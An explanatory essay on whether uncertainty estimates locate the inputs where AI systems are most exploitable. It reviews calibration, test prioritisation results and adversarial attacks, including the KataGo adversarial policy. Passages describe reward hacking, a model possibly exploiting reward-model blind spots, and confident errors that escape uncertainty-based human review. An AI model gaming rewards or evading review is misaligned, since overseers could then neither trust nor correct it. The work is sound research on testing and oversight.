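# Whether uncertainty estimates reliably find where AI systems are most exploitable

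## What uncertainty estimates measure and what makes a system exploitable

An uncertainty estimate is a number attached to an AI system's output that indicates how likely the output is to be wrong, or how little the system knows about the input. Engineers use these estimates to decide when a system should withhold an answer, which examples to label next, and which outputs a person should review. Choosing outputs for human review has become harder as their volume has grown. IT Brief Australia reported that an OpenAI system had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (step-by-step records of an AI agent's work on a programming task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to human teams, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the system. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026)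 describes AI judges at OpenAI that look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, because those were roughly twice as likely to break the company's published rules for its models.

Human reviewers can check only a few of an AI system's outputs, and teams often use uncertainty to choose which ones. A team that can review a thousand outputs checks the thousand with the highest estimated uncertainty, based on either the system itself or a group of models. These may not include the failures an opponent would exploit, because uncertainty and exploitability are different quantities, and one can be low where the other is high.

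### Four measures of uncertainty

For a system that assigns a probability $p(c \mid x)$ to each of $C$ possible answers $c$ to an input $x$, the simplest uncertainty estimate is the top-class probability, $\max_c p(c \mid x)$, which is the probability of the answer the system gives. A system that answers "cat" with probability 0.7 has, by its own estimate, a 30% chance of being wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the top-class probability as the baseline for more elaborate estimates.

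Predictive entropy takes in the whole spread of probabilities and not only the largest:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log_2 p(c \mid x).$$

The result, in bits, is zero when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 C$, when all $C$ answers are equally likely. For example, two answers at 50% each give 1 bit, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.08 bits.

High entropy can come from randomness or ambiguity in the task (aleatoric uncertainty) or from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More data could reduce only the epistemic kind. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a coin flip, for which fifty-fifty is the best possible prediction however much data the model has had. A reviewer cannot tell the two kinds apart from entropy alone, and so may spend much of their time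 on cases where the uncertainty is aleatoric.

To separate the two, engineers train an ensemble: several models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. They then give every model the same input. Where the training data settle the answer, the models should agree; where the data leave it open, nothing holds them together. Ensemble disagreement, the spread among their outputs, serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If each of $M$ models predicts a number, with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance is

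$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2 .$$

The left-hand term is the aleatoric part, the average noise that the models predict. The right-hand term is the variance across the ensemble. For models that choose among answers, one can use the variance of the probabilities they give to each answer.

Mutual information does the same job with entropies. Average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of that average, and the result is the total uncertainty. Take each member's entropy separately, then average, and the result is the aleatoric part. Mutual information is the total minus the aleatoric:

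$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m).$$

Smith and Gal interpret it as the amount one would learn about the model's parameters from seeing the right answer.

Some small cases show how the measures behave. In every case, two models each give some probability to answer A and the rest to answer B.

| Probability of A from each model | Top-class probability of the average | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance across the ensemble |
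|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Top-class probability and total entropy are the same for the coin flip in the top row and the flat contradiction below it, but mutual information and variance differ sharply. When the models give 0.60 and 0.40, they favour different answers, yet mutual information is close to zero. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a known weakness, which Wimmer and colleagues identified in 2023. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that existing estimators perform near-randomly once the task contains a fair amount of real noise.

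Suppose the right answer in the bottom row is B. Both models are then wrong, but every column has the same value it would have if they were right. This output is a confident error, meaning a wrong output with low estimated uncertainty (older papers call it an unknown unknown). It is also a shared error, one that all or most members of an ensemble make in the same direction on the same input. Measuring disagreement can't detect such an error, so *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls this part of epistemic uncertainty "invisible". Switching from entropy to mutual information doesn't help. Mutual information can never exceed total entropy, because no entropy is negative, and Smith and Gal point out that a near-certain prediction forces both to be low. Detecting the error requires an external anchor, meaning a check on correctness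 from outside the models, such as a human label or an exact verifier.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and the same variability can fall on either side depending on the class of models chosen. A deployed language model is a single set of trained weights, in effect an ensemble of one, so its mutual information is zero by construction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that all the model's uncertainty then counts as noise in the task, even when the model lacks the relevant fact.

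Practitioners therefore use substitutes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares three. The first asks the model to state the probability that its answer is right. The second asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true". The third samples many answers to the same question (16 in the paper) and counts how many agree. Strictly, this count measures randomness in how the model generates text. It measures doubt about the facts only if the two coincide, which most work in this line assumes without saying so.

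### Calibration is an average

The usual test of an uncertainty estimate is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy over a given set of inputs. The exact condition is that, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p,$$

so that of all outputs with 80% confidence, 80% are right. To measure departures from it, Matta and colleagues sort outputs into 20 bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. The condition constrains groups of outputs, and that leaves a good deal open about any single one.

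A system that is right 96% of the time and attaches "96%" to every output is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use those scores to decide which outputs to check first. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a language model is also fully calibrated if it ignores the preceding text and predicts each word by its overall frequency. So besides calibration, a reviewer needs discrimination, meaning that wrong outputs tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

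Calibration can also hide variation among outputs with the same score. Let $Q$ be the true probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question about an input is "yes", and $S$ the system's score for that input. *Beyond calibration* (2022) defines the calibrated score as $\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S]$, the average of $Q$ over all inputs that share the score. Inputs with a calibrated score of 90% may all have a true probability of 90%, or half may have a true probability of 100% and the other half 80%. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows that these differences can remain even after the best recalibration that keeps scores in their original order. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026), language models' embeddings (their internal numerical representations of inputs) contained enough information to locate regions of overconfidence that aggregate measures had missed, and an opponent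 might be able to locate them too.

Calibration also depends on the inputs one averages over. Matta and colleagues consider the extreme case of keeping only the inputs that the system gets wrong. Accuracy is then zero at every level of confidence, so a score that is perfectly calibrated over all inputs is badly calibrated over these. A reviewer is in the same position when someone else chooses the inputs and succeeds in finding ones the system gets wrong.

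A team cannot infer the quality of one uncertainty estimate from the calibration of another. In an early experiment, Gleave and Irving (2022), *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, studied ensembles of reward models, which learn from human preferences to score outputs and then stand in for human judgement. The ensembles predicted which of two summaries people would prefer, and their combined probabilities were well calibrated. To test whether disagreement among the members tracked error, Gleave and Irving treated one model, trained on all the human data, as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model and measured how far each ensemble's predictions fell from it. The highest rank correlation between this error and the variance across the ensemble was 0.36, with 42 members, which explains about 13% of the variance in error. They suspected that the members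 were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained model. These were small models on one narrow task, so the figure may not carry over to current systems.

### What an opponent can gain

Exploitability is how much an opponent or optimiser can gain by choosing the inputs or outputs on which a system fails. The word comes from game theory. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, consider two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They compare $v^*$, what a player with the best possible strategy can count on, with what the strategy in question, $\pi$, earns against $b(\pi)$, the opponent best suited to beat it:

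$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)).$$

The exploitability of a pair of strategies is this gap averaged over the players. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who plays at random, so the average result doesn't show the weakness. An opponent who has noticed the habit wins every round.

For AI systems that do not play games, the same contrast exists between expected and worst-case risk. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define both in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, where $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$. Expected risk, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(x,y)$, is the average loss over inputs as they ordinarily arrive. Worst-case risk, $\sup_{(x,y)}\ell(x,y)$, is the largest loss on any input that could arrive. Nobody can search every input, so the paper uses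 an intermediate quantity, adversarial risk, which is the average loss when an adversary shifts each ordinary input, within a limited distance, to make the loss as large as possible.

Even these restricted worst cases cannot be computed exactly in large systems. Two-player no-limit poker has around $10^{160}$ decision points, and computing a perfect counter-strategy requires a pass through all of them. Testers instead run an adversarial search, which generates or alters inputs to make the system fail and uses the results of each attempt to guide the next. An attack found this way gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might do more damage. If the search finds no attack, it may have been too weak to find one that exists.

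Timbers and colleagues could measure how loose the bound was for a few crude poker strategies, because the weaknesses of those strategies can be calculated exactly. For a player who acts at random, the exact figure was 8.80 big blinds (a standard unit of stake) per game. Their learned attack reached 8.71, and an older search built on poker-specific rules reached 5.69. For a player who always calls, the exact figure was 2.33, and the older search did better, reaching 2.31 while the learned attack reached only 1.61. A tester with just one of these tools would have underestimated one player's weakness by about a third without knowing it. Uesato and colleagues found a wider gap in image classification, where a defence that had kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation fell to 0% under a stronger one.

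However, exploitability is a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training the attack needs.

### Attackers and optimisers

The opponent may be a person with a motive, such as a fraudster who probes a payment filter until something gets through. It may also be an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a system to raise a score. In reinforcement learning from a reward model, a language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of output, training makes that kind more common, even if nobody intends it. Gleave and Irving mention earlier work in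 which such training produced high-scoring gibberish. In the same line of work, a summariser learned to copy the opening sentences of articles, apparently because labellers short of time had favoured copies. Gaining a high score from a reward model or judge without the quality the score should measure is usually called reward hacking.

An attacker can find out how a team chooses cases for review and avoid them. An optimiser responds only to the score, so it avoids review only if doing so raises the score. But it makes a huge number of attempts, and each success makes the next more likely, so an error that was rare at the start of training can be widespread by the end. The two can overlap. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the possibility that a capable model with undesirable goals could learn to pursue them by systematically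 exploiting a reward model's blind spots.

### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs. It is 99% confident in 9,000 of them, and 90 of those are wrong. It is 70% confident in the other 1,000, and 300 of those are wrong. The system is perfectly calibrated. A team can review 1,000 of the outputs.

Reviewing 1,000 outputs at random would find 39 of the 390 errors on average. Reviewing the 1,000 least certain outputs finds 300, nearly eight times as many. If reviewers have only the confidence score to go by, no other set of 1,000 would be expected to contain more errors. Correcting those 300 errors would lower the error rate from 3.9% to 0.9%.

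The review is less effective when an opponent chooses the inputs. The 90 remaining errors all have 99% stated confidence, so they are not reviewed. An opponent who finds an input that causes one of them can repeat it, and the system will fail every time without review. Someone who tries ordinary inputs and can recognise a wrong output needs only about 111 attempts on average to find one. Suppose the opponent adds 1,000 copies of that input to another batch with the same make-up. The least certain 1,000 outputs still contain the same 300 errors, but the total number of errors rises to 1,390, so the share that review catches drops from 77% to 22%. Actual accuracy at 99% stated confidence falls to 89%, even though the system has not changed, because its calibration held for the original mix of inputs.

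The example assumes that the system doesn't filter out duplicate inputs and that its errors are repeatable. A duplicate filter would stop literal copies, but it would do less against a failure region, where an opponent can vary the input and still get the failure. A failure region is a set of similar inputs on which the system fails much more often than usual. Repeatability matters because if a wrong answer was a one-time result of random sampling, knowing the input that produced it helps an opponent little.

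With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, review by uncertainty cut the expected risk from 0.039 to 0.009 but left the worst-case risk at 1. Lowering the worst-case risk would require finding all 90 errors among the 9,000, or keeping opponents away from them, and the confidence score doesn't show where they are.

People who test AI systems take four positions on where to look. Some would review the predictions with the highest uncertainty, because errors are most frequent there and each human label is most useful. Others would search adversarially regardless of the stated uncertainty, because only an attempt to make a system fail tests what an opponent could do. A third group would review confident predictions, where an error can persist because nobody checks. A fourth would use disagreement among models to steer an adversarial search toward the inputs where it is most likely to succeed.

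## The case for looking where the system is uncertain

Ranking unlabelled inputs by uncertainty takes little extra computation, because a classifier already computes a probability for each possible answer. Reviewers don't need to design an attack, and every input gets a score, whereas an adversarial search covers only the inputs it reaches. On ordinary data, errors are also much more common among the least certain outputs. Reviewers can add the examples they label to the training data, where uncertain examples tend to improve a system more than random ones.

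### From choosing training data to choosing tests

The idea began as a way to save on training labels. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed training several models on the same labelled examples, then asking a teacher to label an input on which half of the models answer yes and half answer no. Their argument concerns the version space, which is the set of all rules that fit the labels so far. A new input divides this set, of volume $V$, into the rules that answer yes ($V^+$) and the rules that answer no ($V^-$). If all the remaining rules are equally likely, the average information from the label, in bits, is

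$$-\frac{V^+}{V}\log_2\frac{V^+}{V}-\frac{V^-}{V}\log_2\frac{V^-}{V}.$$

This reaches its maximum of one bit when the two parts are equal. Nobody can calculate the volumes for a realistic model, but if a committee drawn at random from the version space splits evenly, that suggests the two parts are about equal.

In the paper's simplest case, a hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and each question reveals whether it is above or below some point. Ten questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow it to 1/1024 of the original range. Ten questions at random points leave about a sixth of the range on average, because more and more of them fall outside the remaining interval and add nothing. In general, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions if a committee chooses them, but only in inverse proportion to that number if they are random. *Information, Prediction,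 and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proved the exponential rate for two-member committees, provided that each question yields at least some fixed positive amount of information. The advantage can take time to appear. When Seung and colleagues trained one simple neural network to imitate another, a committee of two did little better than random questions at first.

These results assume that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule is among the candidates. The true rule is then in the version space, so any answer the whole version space agrees on is right, and errors can occur only where its rules disagree. An ensemble of neural networks has no such guarantee, because its members can all learn the same wrong rule.

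*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) replaced the committee with a single classifier and called the method uncertainty sampling. The method trains a classifier on the labelled examples, estimates a probability for each unlabelled one, has a person label the few closest to 0.5, and repeats. Lewis and Gale tested it on 319,463 Associated Press headlines, sorting them into topics that each covered at most 0.5% of headlines. Each run began with three headlines on the topic and added four labelled headlines in each of 249 rounds.

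For stories about Burma, the resulting 999 labels produced a classifier with an F-score of 0.65. (The F-score penalises both missed stories and false matches, and 1 is perfect.) Labelling the headlines that looked most likely to be about Burma gave 0.20, and using all 319,463 labels gave 0.46. Lewis and Gale warn that the full set probably did badly because their training method coped poorly with so much data. Even so, random selection sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to match uncertainty sampling. Lewis and Gale also note that a single classifier underestimates its uncertainty, and that the method was slow to find more headlines on a topic when the three it started with were not typical. In those runs the classifier was probably confident that stories it had not learned to recognise were off-topic.

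Later researchers used the idea to choose which outputs people should compare for reward models, and to choose inputs for testing. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) ranked unlabelled inputs so that people would label the likely failures first, which testers call test input prioritisation. The same ranking often serves both testing, which looks for inputs on which the current model fails, and active learning, which looks for inputs that will improve the next model. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) found that retraining on the most uncertain images improved accuracy by up to 80% more than retraining on random ones.

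A system can also use uncertainty estimates while it runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes a "supervisor" that accepts predictions whose uncertainty is below a threshold and sends the rest to a fallback, such as a doctor in a diagnostic system.

Researchers use uncertainty to estimate a language model's average performance from a small number of labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second model in place of the unknown right answers to guide which inputs to label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) samples ten answers to each question from such a model, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy across the groups. It then divides the questions into strata by entropy and gives more labels to strata where the target model's loss is expected to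 vary most. To keep the estimate unbiased, it weights each labelled question by the inverse of its chance of selection. This works only if every question has some chance of selection, so the method also samples low-entropy questions, which a reviewer who checks only the least certain outputs would skip. However, the method is designed to estimate average loss, and it can do so accurately without finding rare failures.

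### How to score a ranking

Test prioritisation for classifiers mostly uses four scores. The first section defined top-class probability and entropy. The other two are margin and DeepGini. Margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, and a small margin means high uncertainty. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed

$$\text{DeepGini}(x)=1-\sum_c p(c\mid x)^2,$$

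which is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities would differ. They illustrate it with four inputs and three possible answers. The table adds the other scores.

| Input | Predicted probabilities | Top-class probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.62 |
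| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

All four scores rank the inputs in the same order. This always happens when there are only two possible answers, because each score then depends only on the higher probability. With more answers the rankings can differ, though in practice the differences are small.

To compare rankings, testers use the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For $N$ inputs with $M$ failures, where $TF_i$ is the position of the $i$-th failure in the ranking,

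$$\text{APFD}=1-\frac{TF_1+\dots+TF_M}{NM}+\frac{1}{2N}.$$

Apart from the small correction at the end, this is one minus the average position of a failure, as a fraction of the list. Random order gives 0.5 on average, usually written as 50, whatever the number of failures. A perfect ranking puts the failures in positions 1 to $M$, whose average is $(M+1)/2$, so the highest possible score is

$$1-\frac{M}{2N}.$$

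The highest possible score is 95 if 10% of inputs fail and 75 if half fail. A low score can therefore mean a poor ranking or just many failures. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling scores so that a perfect ranking always gets 1 and the worst possible ranking gets 0, but their figures cannot be compared with unscaled ones.

Of the 10,000 outputs in the first section, the least certain 1,000 contained 300 errors and the other 9,000 contained 90. If the errors are spread evenly within each group, the APFD is about 83, and the highest possible score is 98. A ranking can score this well even though nearly a quarter of the errors are scattered randomly among the confident outputs. APFD also counts each failure once, no matter how often an opponent could repeat it.

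### Results on ordinary and corrupted inputs

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the DeepGini experiments with 32,200 trained models on three image tasks and one text task. On ordinary test data, DeepGini scored between 70.9 and 98.2. Top-class probability, margin and entropy scored within 0.4 points of it on every task. Methods based on neuron coverage, which favour inputs that activate many of a network's neurons, often did no better than random order.

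Weiss and Tonella also tried an estimate closer to an ensemble. They ran each input through the network 200 times, switching off random neurons each time. This scored 90.6 on corrupted handwritten digits, against 87.3 for entropy, but only 60.4 on ordinary film reviews, against 73.5 for entropy. It also took minutes, while the simple scores took seconds.

In a broader comparison, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method called DuFP and tested it against 23 existing ones on six datasets. Three contain small images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and house numbers (SVHN). ImageNet-100 has larger photographs in 100 classes, AGNews has news stories in four categories, and DBPedia has Wikipedia entries in 14. The classifiers were already trained, with accuracies from 80% on CIFAR-10 to 99% on DBPedia.

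For each dataset they ranked three sets of inputs. The ordinary set was the original test data. The corrupted set had accidental damage, such as noise, blur, bad weather, typing errors and wrong autocorrections. The adversarial set was half natural inputs and half attacked ones. They chose each attack at random, from five standard ones for images and two for text. They ran every setting five times and averaged the scores. The ceiling in the table is the formula above applied to each classifier's accuracy on the ordinary data.

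| Dataset | Ceiling, ordinary | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, corrupted | Entropy, adversarial | DuFP, ordinary | DuFP, corrupted | DuFP, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.2 | 83.9 | 54.8 | 52.0 | 87.5 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 50.8 | 78.8 | 72.5 | 55.6 |
| SVHN | 97.7 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 50.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
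| AGNews | 96.7 | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 86.3 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| DBPedia | 99.5 | 90.6 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 84.7 |

On ordinary data, entropy scored between 78 and 91, which is 8 to 12 points below the ceiling. On DBPedia, for example, the classifier got about 680 of its 70,000 test inputs wrong. The average error would be around position 35,000 in a random order and around position 340 in a perfect one. Ranking by entropy put it around position 6,600. This would save a reviewer a lot of work, but an average so far above 340 means that a good number of errors were well down the list, among confident predictions.

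When inputs were corrupted, entropy's score fell by about a point on SVHN and ImageNet-100, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell almost to the score of random ordering. Part of that drop may be because corruption makes more inputs fail, which lowers the highest possible score. The best method on corrupted Fashion-MNIST scored only 58.9.

More complicated methods mostly failed to beat the simple scores. Li and colleagues ranked the methods in each of the 18 settings and averaged the ranks. Entropy and margin both averaged 5.8. Of six newer methods designed to find the causes of failures, one also averaged 5.8 and the rest did worse, from 7.9 to 10.7. The one that tied worked on only half of the settings and took between half an hour and over an hour per dataset, while entropy took less than a tenth of a second. This is strong evidence for reviewing by uncertainty when a team wants to find ordinary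 errors with little computation.

### Results on attacked inputs

On the adversarial sets for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, entropy scored between 50 and 52, barely better than ranking the inputs at random. Better rankings were possible, since a crude count of active neurons scored 69.4 on the same SVHN inputs and DuFP scored 66.8 on the same Fashion-MNIST inputs. The output probabilities did not contain enough information to produce those rankings.

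Entropy scored 83.6 on the adversarial set for ImageNet-100, and 75.8 and 82.6 on the two text sets. Earlier work also found that uncertainty was good at catching attacks. Feng and colleagues reported a rescaled score of 0.991 on handwritten digits with attacked images mixed in.

A likely reason for the difference is how far each attack goes. Some attacks look for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The attacked input lies just across the decision boundary, the line where two answers are equally likely, so the original answer still has a high probability. Weiss and Tonella point out that any score based on output probabilities easily detects such inputs. They consider this an unfair advantage, so they used corrupted inputs in their own tests instead. DeepGini scored over 10 points lower on the corrupted digits than Feng and colleagues had reported for attacked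 ones.

Ma and colleagues observed the effect directly, using an attack that adds noise to an image step by step until the classifier's answer changes. Uncertainty rose as the image approached that point. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between top-class probability and correctness was 0.44 for natural images and 0.87 once they mixed in images from this attack. For 100 images, they then compared the final version, which the classifier got wrong, with the version one step earlier, which it got right. None of their uncertainty scores separated the two well. The scores apparently reflected the unfamiliar noise in both versions rather than the error itself.

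Three of the five image attacks that Li and colleagues used normally continue past the boundary, changing the image up to a fixed limit in whatever direction raises the loss. If the network is easy to fool, the image can end up deep inside the region for a wrong answer, where the network is confident. An adversarial set might then contain some failures at the top of the ranking and others at the bottom, which could average out to a score near 50. Failures scattered evenly through the ranking would give the same score. A team that can review only the top of the ranking would find many failures if they were split between the two ends, but would do no better than chance if they were scattered evenly. This is an inference from how the attacks work, because Li and colleagues give a single score for all five attacks together.

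It also cannot explain the high score on ImageNet-100, where the same five attacks were used. Many of the attacked images there may not have fooled the classifier. Since APFD cannot exceed $1-M/(2N)$, DuFP's score of 85.1 means the classifier got at most 30% of the inputs wrong. Half of the inputs were natural, and the classifier normally gets about 11% of those wrong, so at most about half of the attacked images can have fooled it. A similar calculation for DBPedia gives at most about 60% of attacked texts. Fewer successful attacks raise the maximum possible APFD, and the attacks that did succeed may have done so narrowly. Text attacks also usually replace one word at a time and stop when the answer changes, which would leave the text near the boundary. These explanations fit the scores, but confirming them would require the success rate and the final confidence for each attack.

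If they are right, reviewing the cases where the system is uncertain offers some protection against an opponent who stops at the first success, because that opponent would have to push further to avoid review. None of these attacks was designed to lower the uncertainty estimate, though an informed opponent could do that too.

### Signals from inside the network

The simple scores use only the output probabilities, so they rank confident errors alongside confident correct answers. Some researchers have tried to separate the two using information from earlier in the network.

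*FAST* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that some internal features contribute almost nothing to correct predictions but can inflate confidence in wrong ones. For each class, the method takes confident correct examples, sets one feature at a time to zero, and records how much the confidence falls. It then switches off the features that mattered least and recomputes the probabilities for each new input. This should reduce confidence somewhat in answers that were confidently wrong, while keeping it high for correct ones.

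On ordinary data, FAST raised the average APFD from about 83 to 85.4, and with small review budgets it found 13.6% more errors than the simple scores. In the later comparison by Li and colleagues, however, it did worse than all four simple scores, with an average rank of 8.3. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to be the reason, since Jialuo Chen is an author of both papers. But the later comparison used different models, and three of its six datasets were new.

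Another approach measures how far an input is from the training data. An image unlike anything in the training set can still be far from every decision boundary, so the network classifies it with confidence. On ordinary data, distance alone is a weaker guide than entropy. In tests by Weiss and Tonella, a distance-based score reached 92.5 on handwritten digits and 61.2 on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.2 and 71.0 for entropy. Ranking the digits by distance took over 17 minutes.

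DuFP combines distance with ambiguity between classes. For each input it takes $z$, the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, and compares them with the activations for the training examples of each class. If the nearest examples of class $c$ are close, the estimated density $\hat f(z\mid c)$ is high. Combining the densities with the frequency of each class gives a probability for each class, and from these DuFP computes two scores:

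$$s_{\text{amb}}=\frac{\hat P(c^{*}\mid z)}{\hat P(\hat c\mid z)},\qquad s_{\text{atyp}}=\frac{1}{\hat f(z\mid \hat c)}.$$

$\hat c$ is the answer the network gave and $c^{*}$ is its strongest competitor. The ambiguity score, $s_{\text{amb}}$, is high when the competitor is nearly as probable as the given answer, or more probable. The atypicality score, $s_{\text{atyp}}$, is high when few training examples of the predicted class are nearby, even if no other class is a serious competitor. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average, with 0.8 on ambiguity and 0.2 on atypicality.

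Li and colleagues tested the full range of weights and found that combining the ambiguity and atypicality scores usually worked better than using either alone, with ambiguity as the main signal. For ImageNet-100, they reduced the weight on atypicality to 0.01 because the dataset has many classes with few training examples each, which makes the density estimates less reliable.

DuFP had the best score in 14 of the 18 settings and the second best in the other four. Its gains over entropy were small, between 0.6 and 5 points, except on the adversarial sets for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, where it gained about 15 points. Distance from the training data explains only part of these gains, because DuFP's ambiguity score also uses internal activations, while entropy uses only the output.

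Even on these two sets, DuFP scored only 66.8 and 65.8, while a perfect ranking would have scored about 73 if every attack had succeeded and more if some had failed. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, DuFP scored only 55.6. The neuron count that beat it on SVHN is no alternative, because it scored 31.9 on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images, far worse than random order. Li and colleagues suggest that attacks may happen to activate neurons that are rarely active otherwise.

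DuFP is also more demanding than entropy. It needs the training data and access to the network's activations, and it took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per dataset. It works only for classifiers with a fixed list of answers, because it compares each input with training examples of the predicted class. A system that generates text has no predicted class, so Li and colleagues exclude generative systems from its scope.

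## The case for adversarial search

Ranking by uncertainty only orders inputs that a team already has. If a failure occurs once in ten million ordinary inputs, a sample of 10,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing it. An adversarial search generates new inputs and looks for failures whether or not the system is confident. People who favour this approach argue that the worst failures are rare in ordinary use, so testers have to optimise for failure directly.

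Optimising for failure differs from looking for unfamiliar inputs. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that have learned a board game from sequences of moves. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. If $h$ is the game so far and $M$ gives the model's probabilities, the attacker plays the legal move $a$ that maximises

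$$\max_{b\ \text{illegal}} M(b \mid h, a),$$

which is the probability of the model's likeliest illegal reply. An older attack, included for comparison, plays the legal moves to which the model gave the lowest probability. That leads to unusual positions, where errors may be more common, but nothing in the attack favours the positions where the model actually errs.

### An adversary for KataGo

The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than people do. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search looks ahead before each move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any weakness that is easy to find.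 Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose to attack KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

The adversary was a program trained on games against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal Go program predicts its opponent's moves as if they were its own. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so training began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

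Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without tree search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule limiting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

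They repeated the attack against the patched program. Training the new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

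KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave little warning of a loss. In a typical lost game, the estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapsed just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo had many earlier opportunities to save its stones. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling, so a monitor for sudden swings might have caught those games. But ranking positions by KataGo's uncertainty would have put many of the decisive ones near the bottom.

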